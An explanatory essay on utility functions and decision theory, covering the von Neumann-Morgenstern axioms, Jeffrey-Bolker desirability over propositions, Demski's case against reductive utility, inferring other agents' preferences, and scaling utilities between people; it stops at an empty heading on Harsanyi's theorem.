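# Utility functions for preferences about other agents, computations, non-physical things and unbounded value

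## What a utility function is and what it assumes

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent here is anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person. An agent that follows the theory assigns a number to each possible outcome, and this assignment is its utility function. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

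People have preferences about much more than the money, holidays and weather of typical textbook examples. A woman may want her friend to get whatever the friend wants, without having a view about what that should be. A mathematician may want Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to be true. A missionary may want souls to be saved, though souls are not part of physics and may not exist. A fourth person may value each extra year of life exactly as much as the one before, without limit. Expected utility theory does not restrict what preferences can be about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that they need not be selfish, since a parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die. The theory does place demands on the form of preferences, and all four examples have difficulty meeting them.

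### Outcomes and lotteries

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. If they enjoy lemonade more on a hot day, "I drink lemonade this weekend" leaves out too much to be an outcome. "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" may be one, unless they also care whether a friend who loves lemonade is there to share it. Likewise, the first woman's outcomes must include what her friend wants and whether the friend got it, and the missionary's must include the fate of the souls.

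A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The notation pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B can themselves be lotteries. For example, a lottery might offer a 40 percent chance of a banana and a 60 percent chance of a coin toss between a million dollars and death. Multiplying the probabilities gives a one-stage lottery with a 40 percent chance of a banana, a 30 percent chance of a million dollars and a 30 percent chance of death. Under the theory, the two lotteries are equally good. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of utility, makes this a separate axiom, while other presentations leave it as a technical background assumption. A gambler who enjoys the coin toss for its own sake violates it, unless the outcomes are defined to include that enjoyment.

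### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions that preferences over lotteries must meet for a utility function to exist. These conditions are now usually stated as four axioms.

Completeness is the assumption that for any two lotteries A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both, in which case the agent is indifferent. But someone may have no answer when asked whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and having no answer differs from thinking the two equally good. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires an answer. The common weaker requirement, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that it should be possible to extend the agent's preferences to cover every pair of lotteries without violating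 the other axioms.

Transitivity says that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The traditional defence is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If they start with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ending up with A again and less money. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer counts against transitivity. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each giving a slightly stronger electric shock than the last, and receives 10,000 dollars for every step up. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at each step he prefers to move up and take the money. Yet at setting 1,000 he is in agony and would prefer to be back at 0 with no money.

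Continuity requires that if lottery A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. Many people think that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. This answer has less force against someone who ranks one kind of good strictly above another. Suppose the missionary holds that a saved soul outweighs any amount of earthly comfort. Let A be a saved soul, B comfort and C neither. She prefers any positive chance of A, however small, to B, but a zero chance leaves her with C, which is worse than B. So no p makes her indifferent, and no assignment of real numbers fits her preferences. A practical drawback of her position is that comfort would hardly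 ever affect her choices, since almost every act has some tiny effect on the chance that a soul is saved.

Independence says that if A is at least as good as B, then pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, whatever C may be. An ingredient that two lotteries share should make no difference to the choice between them. The best-known challenge comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. One ticket comes out of a hundred, and the four lotteries pay as follows, in dollars:

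| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and also prefer L3 to L4. But L1 and L2 differ only in the first two columns, and in the same way that L3 and L4 do. Preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34·u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0). Preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller, so no utility function u can represent both preferences.

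Describing the outcomes more fully can reconcile these preferences with the axiom. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed 2,400 dollars brings regret, so it is a different outcome from winning nothing in L3. But the same method could excuse any pattern of choice, and the theory would then give no guidance because no choice could violate it. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead leaves the outcomes alone and weakens the axiom, so that an agent's attitude to risk is separate from its utilities.

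The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times u. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every step mechanically, so the proof is very unlikely to contain an error. People can still dispute whether to accept the axioms, and whether a given preference can be expressed in terms of the outcomes and lotteries that the theorem needs.

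### From choices to numbers

Utility can be measured by hand. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, we can give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and vary the chances in the lottery until the traveller has no preference between the two options. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok must have the same utility as the lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

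A slight change to the method gives utilities for prizes outside the range from Amsterdam (utility 0) to Cardiff (utility 1). If Dublin is better than Cardiff, we look for a lottery between Dublin and Amsterdam that is exactly as good as Cardiff for certain. If a fifty-fifty lottery is, Dublin has utility 2, because half of 2 is 1. In general, if the lottery needs a chance x of the better prize, that prize has utility 1/x. For a city worse than Amsterdam, we find a lottery between that city and Cardiff that is as good as Amsterdam. If the lottery needs a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the worse city has utility −3, since 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−3) = 0.

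The same procedure shows what the fourth person's preference commits her to. If no extra years of life has utility 0, one extra year has utility 1, and every year counts the same, then n extra years have utility n. She must therefore be indifferent between one extra year for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of a million extra years, with no extra years otherwise. Many people who agree that each year is worth as much as the last would prefer the certain year. If they do, their utility for years of life is not linear, even though they thought it was.

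This method measures utility by assuming that the agent already maximises it, which may look circular. *Preference* replies that we measure any quantity we can't observe directly by assuming a link between it and something we can observe, then reasoning back. The method can also fail. With the missionary, the search for an indifference point would never end. The method works for exactly those agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

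The choice of 0 and 1 as starting points was arbitrary. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Every new number is four times the old one plus one. If u represents an agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. The probabilities in a lottery sum to one, so each expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b and the ranking stays the same. Any other kind of change can alter the ranking of some lotteries, so utility is unique only up to scale and zero point. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is "twice" the first only in Celsius.

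A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices under uncertainty. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and a walker prefers being dry without an umbrella to being dry with one, and prefers both to getting wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4, so taking it is better. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is better. The choice depends on the ratios between differences in utility, which can be determined from a person's choices among lotteries. Those choices don't provide a common unit for comparing one person's utilities with another's, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants her friend to get what the friend wants.

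### States and acts

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, each lottery comes with its probabilities. Outside casinos, people mostly have to judge the probabilities themselves. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this with a theory based on states of the world, which the agent does not control, and acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella is an act that yields a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Given Savage's axioms, preferences among acts determine a single probability function P over states and a utility function u, unique up to scale and zero point as before. The expected utility of an act f is the sum over states s of P(s)·u(f(s)). The probabilities come from betting behaviour, since someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine thinks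 rain more likely. The theory requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including many that nobody could perform. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that Savage needs an act that brings total bliss for everyone in every state, even the states in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. Jeffrey's later theory avoids such acts by attaching value to propositions.

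### What a program can work out

All of these theorems prove that a utility function exists, but not that the agent or anyone else can calculate its values. A function is computable if some program, given any input and any desired precision, always halts with an answer that close to the true value. The square root function is computable, even though most square roots have endless decimals. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that some well-defined functions are not computable. In particular, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. So an agent that assigns utility 1 to every program that halts and 0 to every program that doesn't has a utility function that no machine can evaluate in all cases.

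An agent also needs probabilities before it sees any evidence. One proposal, from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is the universal prior. Each hypothesis is a program that generates the agent's possible observations, and its weight is roughly 2 to the power −L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the same observations. A hypothesis that needs 10 bits gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits about one in a million. Every computable hypothesis gets some weight, so the agent never rules one out before seeing evidence. The universal prior is not itself computable, because Turing's result implies that no program can always find the shortest program, though a program can approximate the weights from below.

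### Three tests

Whether an expected-utility agent can have an unusual kind of preference depends on three conditions. The utility must be well defined, meaning that each outcome and each lottery the agent may face gets exactly one finite number. The agent must be able to evaluate it, and a best option must exist. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. A utility function over halting programs, for example, is well defined, but the agent cannot evaluate it. Or suppose a genie lets someone who always wants more years of life name any whole number and promises her that many extra years. She can work out the utility of every answer, but no answer is best because a larger number is always better. An upper limit on utility would not be enough to fix this. If naming n had utility 1 − 1/n, every answer would have utility below 1, but the next number would still be better. A finite list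 of options always has a best one, provided that each option has a definite utility.

Describing an outcome for the woman and her friend assumes that there is a settled fact about what the friend prefers. This assumption may not hold. If the woman wants only what her friend wants, and the friend wants only what the woman wants, their utilities u and v obey u = v and v = u. Setting u and v to the same number satisfies both equations, whatever the number is, so the utility is not well defined.

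For preferences about whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, the assumption that every outcome in a lottery could happen is doubtful. The conjecture is true in all possible circumstances or in none, so a fifty-fifty lottery between its truth and its falsity includes an impossible outcome. Ordinary probability theory assigns probability one to every logical truth, so it can't represent the uncertainty of a mathematician who hasn't yet worked out whether the conjecture is true. It is also doubtful that anyone can evaluate the outcome. A long enough search will find a counterexample if the conjecture is false, but the search will never end if it is true, and there may be no proof to find.

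The missionary's preference assumes that the things in her list of outcomes exist, or at least that the list will still apply after she learns more about the world. If there are no souls, it is unclear whether her outcome counts as all souls being saved or none.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in the form given here, assumes a finite set of outcomes, which is a problem for the person who wants more years of life without limit. Each length of life has a definite utility for her, but a lottery over infinitely many lengths can have an expected utility that is not a finite number. The theorem does not cover such lotteries, and the usual ways of extending it to them require utility to be bounded.

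## Whether utility belongs to worlds or to propositions

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an outcome describes everything the agent cares about, but the theory doesn't specify which terms the description uses. The choice of terms hardly matters when the agent is choosing between cocoa and lemonade. It matters much more when the agent cares about beauty or the suffering of animals, because a complete list of the positions of particles includes neither.

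### Reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is one possible physical configuration of the universe, and facts about its basic constituents, such as quarks or vibrating strings, determine every other fact about it. A utility function assigns a real number to each world, and some program must be able to compute that number. Demski says he had never seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he thinks many people assume most of it.

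The view is attractive because it allows for preferences about things people will never observe, such as a parent's wish that a child flourish long after the parent's death. It is also compatible with minor exceptions, such as uncertainty about where in the universe one is. But it implies that once the physical facts are fixed, nothing about value can remain uncertain, and any moral facts must follow from the physical ones.

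Suppose a painter wants a valley to stay beautiful, and her utility function takes in the state of every particle in the universe and returns a number. The function must pick out the valley from among the particles and measure its beauty, so it has to contain what Demski calls a beauty-detector. The utility function of someone who wants animals not to suffer needs a consciousness-detector. This has to determine whether any given arrangement of particles, such as an octopus, feels anything, and nobody knows how to write either detector.

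If the function exists even though nobody can write it down, as a defender could argue, then utility is well defined, but the agent still can't evaluate it. The reductive view also leaves out a kind of uncertainty that people seem to have. A biologist who knew every physical fact about an octopus might still think it only 60 percent likely that the animal feels pain. On the reductive view, she already knows which world she is in, and that world has one utility, so her 60 percent estimate can't affect the calculation.

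Another defence is to describe worlds in the agent's own concepts instead of particles, as the cocoa and lemonade example did. The painter then needs no detector, because "the valley is beautiful" is already part of the description. But a description of a world must be complete, and Demski suggests that there may be no complete description, since an agent might always be able to add another detail. For example, the painter may describe every tree in the valley and then realise that her description fits both a world with birdsong and a world without it.

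### Propositions without worlds

Demski's alternative is the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it axioms, which he presented to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theory starts from propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. If A and B are among the agent's propositions, so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A", so the propositions form a Boolean algebra. The agent's acts are also propositions, such as "I go for a swim", so the theory doesn't need Savage's division between states and acts.

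Every proposition except the impossible one has a probability and a desirability, the value the agent assigns to its being true. A world would be a proposition specific enough to settle all the others. Bolker's axioms exclude such propositions by requiring that any possible proposition can be split into more specific ones. Jeffrey may not have been committed to this, and Demski needs only the weaker point that the theory does not have to assume worlds.

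Desirability follows an averaging rule. If someone prefers one museum to another, the prospect of visiting one or the other should fall between the two in their ranking, as *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of the theory, illustrates. Where it falls depends on how likely each visit is. For two incompatible propositions A and B, with P for probability and des for desirability, the rule is:

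des(A or B) = [P(A)·des(A) + P(B)·des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

John Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a swim that may cause cramp. Suppose "I swim and don't get cramp" has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, while "I swim and get cramp" has probability 0.1 and desirability −10. The desirability of "I swim" is then (3 − 1)/0.4 = 5. If the swimmer came to think cramp was more likely and the two probabilities were reversed, the desirability of "I swim" would be −5.

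The −10 for cramp is itself an average. It might combine a 0.08 probability of getting back to shore alone, with desirability −8, and a 0.02 probability of needing rescue, with desirability −18. Each of those splits further, without ever reaching a final layer of outcomes whose value is independent of the swimmer's beliefs. The agent values propositions directly and only has to keep the values consistent with the averaging rule. In the reductive view, by contrast, the agent values worlds first, and the value of a proposition is the average utility of the worlds in which it is true.

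The painter can therefore assign a desirability to "the valley stays beautiful" without saying which arrangements of particles would make it true. Her algebra can also include statements about quarks, but they have no special status. The biologist's 60 percent becomes the probability of "the octopus feels pain", given everything she knows about its body. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

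Someone with a utility function over worlds can switch to propositions without losing anything, because averaging that function over the worlds where a proposition is true gives the proposition's desirability. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) start from complete states of the world and give axioms under which preferences among events have exactly this form. Jeffrey's rule for combining values therefore also works when utility is defined on worlds. Assigning values directly to propositions matters for agents like the painter, who can judge propositions but has no complete descriptions of worlds to judge.

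### Bolker's theorem

Bolker proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's preferences among propositions can be represented by functions P and des that obey the rule above, such that the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when des(A) is at least as high as des(B). The agent must rank every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one, and the ranking must be transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. It must also satisfy the axioms of averaging and impartiality. The algebra must contain no worlds, and it must include the disjunction ("A or B or C ...") of any set of incompatible propositions in it, even an infinite set.

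The averaging axiom requires only that "A or B" rank strictly between A and B when the agent prefers one to the other, and equal to both when the agent is indifferent between them. This is too weak on its own because, as Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, some rankings satisfy the axiom even though no combination of probabilities and desirabilities would produce them. The impartiality axiom excludes those rankings.

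The impartiality axiom concerns a way of comparing how probable the agent thinks two propositions are. Suppose she is indifferent between A and B, which both have desirability 10, and C has desirability −10 and probability 0.1. No two of the three can be true together. If A has probability 0.3, "A or C" has desirability 5. If B has probability 0.1, "B or C" has desirability 0. Combining C with the more probable proposition gives a desirability further from C's, so if she were indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", A and B would be equally probable. The axiom requires this test for equal probability to give the same result whichever third proposition we use, provided that she is not indifferent between it and A. Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory because the reason for accepting it comes from expected utility theory, which it is supposed to help establish. He adds that one of Savage's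 axioms has the same defect.

The theory has no counterpart to the independence axiom. Independence covers mixtures of A and C in any proportions, whereas "A or C" combines them only in proportion to the probabilities the agent already gives them. The agent never has to rank a gamble in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, or a Savage act that brings bliss even after a meteor has wiped out humanity. Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

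### How far preferences fix the numbers

Because the theory uses fewer preferences, it pins down the numbers less tightly. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, only the scale and zero point of utility are arbitrary. In Jeffrey's, the probabilities can change too. Suppose a proposition that is certain to be true, such as "I swim or I don't", has desirability 0. Pick a number c, multiply the probability of each proposition A by 1 + c·des(A), and divide its desirability by the same factor. With c = 0.05, the swimmer's numbers change as follows:

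| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim without cramp | 0.3 | 10 | 0.45 | 6.67 |
| Swim with cramp | 0.1 | −10 | 0.05 | −20 |
| Swim | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| No swim | 0.6 | −3.33 | 0.5 | −4 |

The order of desirabilities is unchanged, and the new numbers obey the averaging rule. For example, the desirability of "I swim" is (0.45 × 6.67 − 0.05 × 20)/0.5 = 4. Both sets of numbers fit the same preferences, so we cannot tell from these preferences whether the swimmer thinks she will probably stay on the beach or thinks it an even chance. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, note that, in general, preferences may not even determine which of two propositions an agent thinks more probable. Bolker proved that the only other sets of numbers that fit the same preferences come from adjustments of this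 kind, combined with changes of scale and zero point.

The possible values of c depend on whether desirability is bounded. The factor 1 + c·des(A) must be positive for every proposition, since otherwise some probability would be zero or negative. If c = 0.05, every proposition must have a desirability above −20. If drowning has desirability −1,000, a positive c must be smaller than 0.001. If desirability has no lower limit, c cannot be positive, and if it has no upper limit, c cannot be negative. If it has neither limit, c must be 0, so the probabilities are unique and only the scale and zero point of desirability remain arbitrary.

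The axioms permit unbounded desirability, as Broome confirms, although each proposition's desirability must be finite. If A had infinite desirability, "A or B" would too, making it exactly as good as A instead of worse. In other theories, unbounded utility causes trouble through the St Petersburg game, which offers prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Constructing this gamble requires attaching chosen probabilities to prizes, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow.

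The protection would fail if an agent's own beliefs gave those probabilities to incompatible propositions with those desirabilities, because their disjunction would have no finite value and Bolker's axioms could not all hold. The person who wants extra years of life without limit can still satisfy the axioms if she thinks long lives unlikely enough. For example, if she gives n extra years a probability of 1/2ⁿ and each year is worth 1, the expected value is 2.

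If desirability is unbounded in only one direction, the lack of a limit is not a feature of the preferences themselves. Suppose desirability has no upper limit but always stays above −20. The adjustment with c = 0.05 keeps the preferences the same, but it turns a desirability of 10,000 into about 19.96, and no proposition reaches 20. Preferences that are unbounded in both directions are different because no adjustment makes them bounded. Jeffrey gave an exact test for such preferences, but Broome considers it hard to interpret and finds no clear account of what is special about them.

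James Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks nobody should have unbounded preferences, because of the St Petersburg game, so he expects that preferences usually won't determine unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory. He does not count this against Jeffrey. Rival theories get unique probabilities by assuming that the agent can rank implausible prospects. One of them requires an act that, if performed, could make someone indifferent between an asteroid killing everyone in five minutes and a thousand years of peace. Joyce would instead add separate axioms about which propositions the agent thinks more likely, and he shows that these can make the probabilities unique. He points out that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely. The drawback is that preferences alone no longer reveal everything the agent believes, as Savage's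 theory aimed for them to do.

### Good news and good results

Causal decision theorists object that desirability measures how welcome the news of an act would be, whereas a choice should depend on what the act causes. Broome illustrates this with a game that the philosopher David Lewis discussed. You and your twin each choose to be nice or nasty. If both are nice, you each get 5, and if both are nasty, you each get 1. If only one is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You care only about your own payoff, and the two of you think so alike that your twin will probably choose as you do.

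If the probability of a match is 0.9, the desirability of being nice is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. An agent who picks the more desirable act will be nice. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin chooses, you get more by being nasty.

Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to using desirability as a guide to choice, but not to using it as a measure of value. If you learned that you were going to be nice, you would have reason to be pleased, since your twin would probably be nice too. Joyce's reply connects value more closely with choice. He keeps Jeffrey's rule for averaging values but judges an act using the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she performs it, which take into account her beliefs about causes. If p is the chance that your twin is nice, and your choice does not affect it, being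 nice is worth 5p and being nasty is worth 6p + 1, which is always more. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) extends Bolker's theorem to preferences under a supposition, so the same theorem can support either method of choosing.

This is a strong reply because it shows that someone can accept propositions as the bearers of value and still reject Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts. Using probabilities under a supposition also lets an agent rank the options she has rejected. Jeffrey's formula can't do this once she is certain what she will do, because every alternative then has probability zero and the formula assigns it no value.

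### The language of propositions

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Demski's essay, agrees that a theory should let people value things described in their own concepts, and that tying utility to physics causes trouble whenever physical theories change. But she thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and prove that the result gives useful guidance. She also disagrees that utility functions must be abandoned, because her own framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the same problem and keeps them.

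Demski's answer relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, and revising them as the agent reasons. On this approach, an agent may update its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to find a series of bets that exploits them. Demski's essay only sketches how this would work for values, and Kosoy is not convinced.

Jeffrey's theory can meet part of her demand on its own. When an agent learns for certain that E is true, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". When the swimmer learns that she will get cramp if she swims, the value of swimming falls from 5 to −10. But this works only when E is already in the agent's algebra. The painter who has never thought about birdsong has no proposition about it to update on, and Bolker's axioms provide no way to add one.

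They also don't connect "the valley is beautiful" with anything she can see. To decide whether to oppose a dam, she has to judge how likely the valley is to stay beautiful if the dam is built. She needs such judgements only for the situations she considers, which is much less demanding than having a beauty-detector that works on every possible arrangement of particles. But she still needs some basis for these judgements, and Kosoy's objection still applies to that requirement.

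## Identifying another agent's preferences and putting them on a scale

A woman who wants her friend to get whatever he wants can't complete her utility function until she knows what he wants and how much weight to give it relative to what she wants for herself. If she cares about everyone, she also has to know which things have preferences. She may also be able to change other people's preferences, which would be an odd way to satisfy them.

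### Finding agents in a physical world

On the reductive view, the woman needs a preference-detector, just as the painter needed a beauty-detector. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) describes one. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, so this detector has to find every agent in a world.

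He replaces real physics with a cellular system, a simpler kind of physics made up of cells and a rule. Each cell is in one of a finite number of states, and the rule determines the states of all the cells at each time step from their states at the previous one. A structure is any finite set of cells and their current states. A person in such a world would be a structure, but so would half a person, or a person and some of the surrounding air. A history is the infinite sequence of world states, and a utility function assigns a number to each history.

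Nothing in the rule labels a structure with a goal. Oesterheld therefore asks which goal someone would probably have had if they had chosen this structure to promote it. Writing s for the structure's existence at a given time step and u for a utility function, Bayes' rule gives:

P(u | s) = P(s | u)·P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests the universal prior, which gives simple goals more weight. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent with goal u would choose this structure over the others that could occupy the same cells. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u)·P(u) over all utility functions.

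Suppose the cells could hold 1,000 different structures and there are only three utility functions, with prior probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first rewards keeping a certain region alive, the second rewards disorder, and the third gives every history 0. Our structure is unusually good at keeping the region alive, so an agent with the first goal would choose it with probability 0.011. Disorder grows whatever the cells contain, and the third function ranks all histories equally, so an agent with either of those goals has no reason to favour this structure and would choose it with probability 0.001. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.0011, 0.0001 and 0.0008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.002, gives the three goals probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.4. The first two goals had the same prior, but the second ends up less probable because disorder would have grown with any structure.

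The structure's welfare is the sum of the utilities that each function assigns to the actual history, weighted by that function's probability. If the history scores 10 on the first function and 4 on the second, welfare is 0.55 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.7. An average like this normally reflects our ignorance of the true value, but Oesterheld denies that there is one here, because the structure is all that exists.

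Finally, he adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. He needs no list of agents because he expects nearly all the probability for a meaningless structure to fall on constant utility functions, which cannot affect any comparison between histories.

Oesterheld admits that this total can diverge, a problem that unbounded utility also causes, and that its value can depend on the order in which we add the terms. He suggests subtracting one history's terms from another's and checking whether the differences add up to more than zero. If this gives no answer, the two histories may be incomparable, which would violate completeness. No program can compute the total, which makes it hard to rule out another possibility he raises, that trivial structures with trivial preferences dominate the comparison. Structures also overlap. A person without one fingernail is a separate structure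 from the whole person, so the sum includes nearly the same person a vast number of times, and more times for a large body than for a small one.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

The formula also assumes that agents are approximately rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It models a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, forgetfulness and bad reasoning. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and a pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

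Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since we can choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Suppose the woman's friend always reaches the station just after his train has left. He may want to catch it and plan badly, or want to miss it and plan well. Watching him in every possible situation would not tell us which, and neither would asking him, because his answer is more behaviour.

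Choosing the simplest explanation, measured by program length as in the universal prior, doesn't solve this problem. Any program that describes a fitting pair of planner and reward function also gives us the behaviour, once we apply the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs are about that simple. In one, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is 0 for everything. In another, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. We can also take a sensible explanation and reverse both the friend's wants and his planning. The behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether he wants to catch the train.

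Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because a realistic planner must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to include the size of each effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice in Allais's lotteries was rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who chooses L2 and L3 may be making an error or avoiding regret. The conjecture also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible pair the shortest program.

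Yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs, not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The woman can rely on hers, but the preferences she finds will then depend partly on them. Oesterheld's assumption of approximate rationality is a normative assumption too. It makes a systematic mistake count as evidence of a preference for its results, so his detector would count the missed trains as some evidence that the friend likes missing trains.

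### Choosing a scale

Suppose the woman does know her friend's preferences, including his preferences over lotteries. She is deciding whether they should stay in or go out. For her, staying in is worth 3 and going out 1. For him, staying in is worth 0 and going out 1. If she adds the two, staying in wins by 3 to 2. If she first multiplies his utilities by 3, they become 0 and 3, and going out wins by 4 to 3. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

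Oesterheld points out that u and 2·u represent the same preferences but count differently in a sum, a problem he leaves unsolved. In his construction, it arises even within a single structure. A rational agent would make the same choices with goal u as with goal 2·u, so only the prior can favour one over the other. The prior would do so because of a difference in program length, which is a strange reason to give someone's preferences twice the weight.

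One solution is range scaling, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Variance scaling divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Rank scaling ignores the sizes of the differences and gives each option one point for every option that the person finds no better, including itself. These methods can all disagree. Suppose the woman and her friend are choosing among five places for a holiday:

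| Place | Her utility | His utility | Range total | Variance total | Rank total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | **2.77** | 6 |
| Berlin | 1 | 20 | **1.05** | 2.70 | 7 |
| Cairo | 6 | 12 | 0.90 | 2.37 | **8** |
| Delhi | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Edinburgh | 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 6 |

Range scaling selects Berlin, variance scaling Athens and rank scaling Cairo.

All three methods are also sensitive to options that nobody would choose. If a sixth place is added, worth 0 to her and −20 to him, his range doubles from 20 to 40. Athens is then worth 0.5 to him instead of 0, while Berlin is still worth 1. Athens now has a total of 1.5 and Berlin 1.05, so range scaling selects Athens. The woman could avoid this by measuring the range over all possible outcomes instead of the available ones, but someone with unbounded utility has no finite range. Variance scaling has the same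 weakness, because an extra option changes the variance. Rank scaling treats his 10-point drop from Cairo to Edinburgh the same as his 1-point drop from Edinburgh to Delhi, and adding a few dull places that rank between two others would widen the gap between those two.

A more basic objection to these methods is that if holidays matter enormously to the friend and hardly at all to the woman, each method removes that difference before the comparison begins.

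### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

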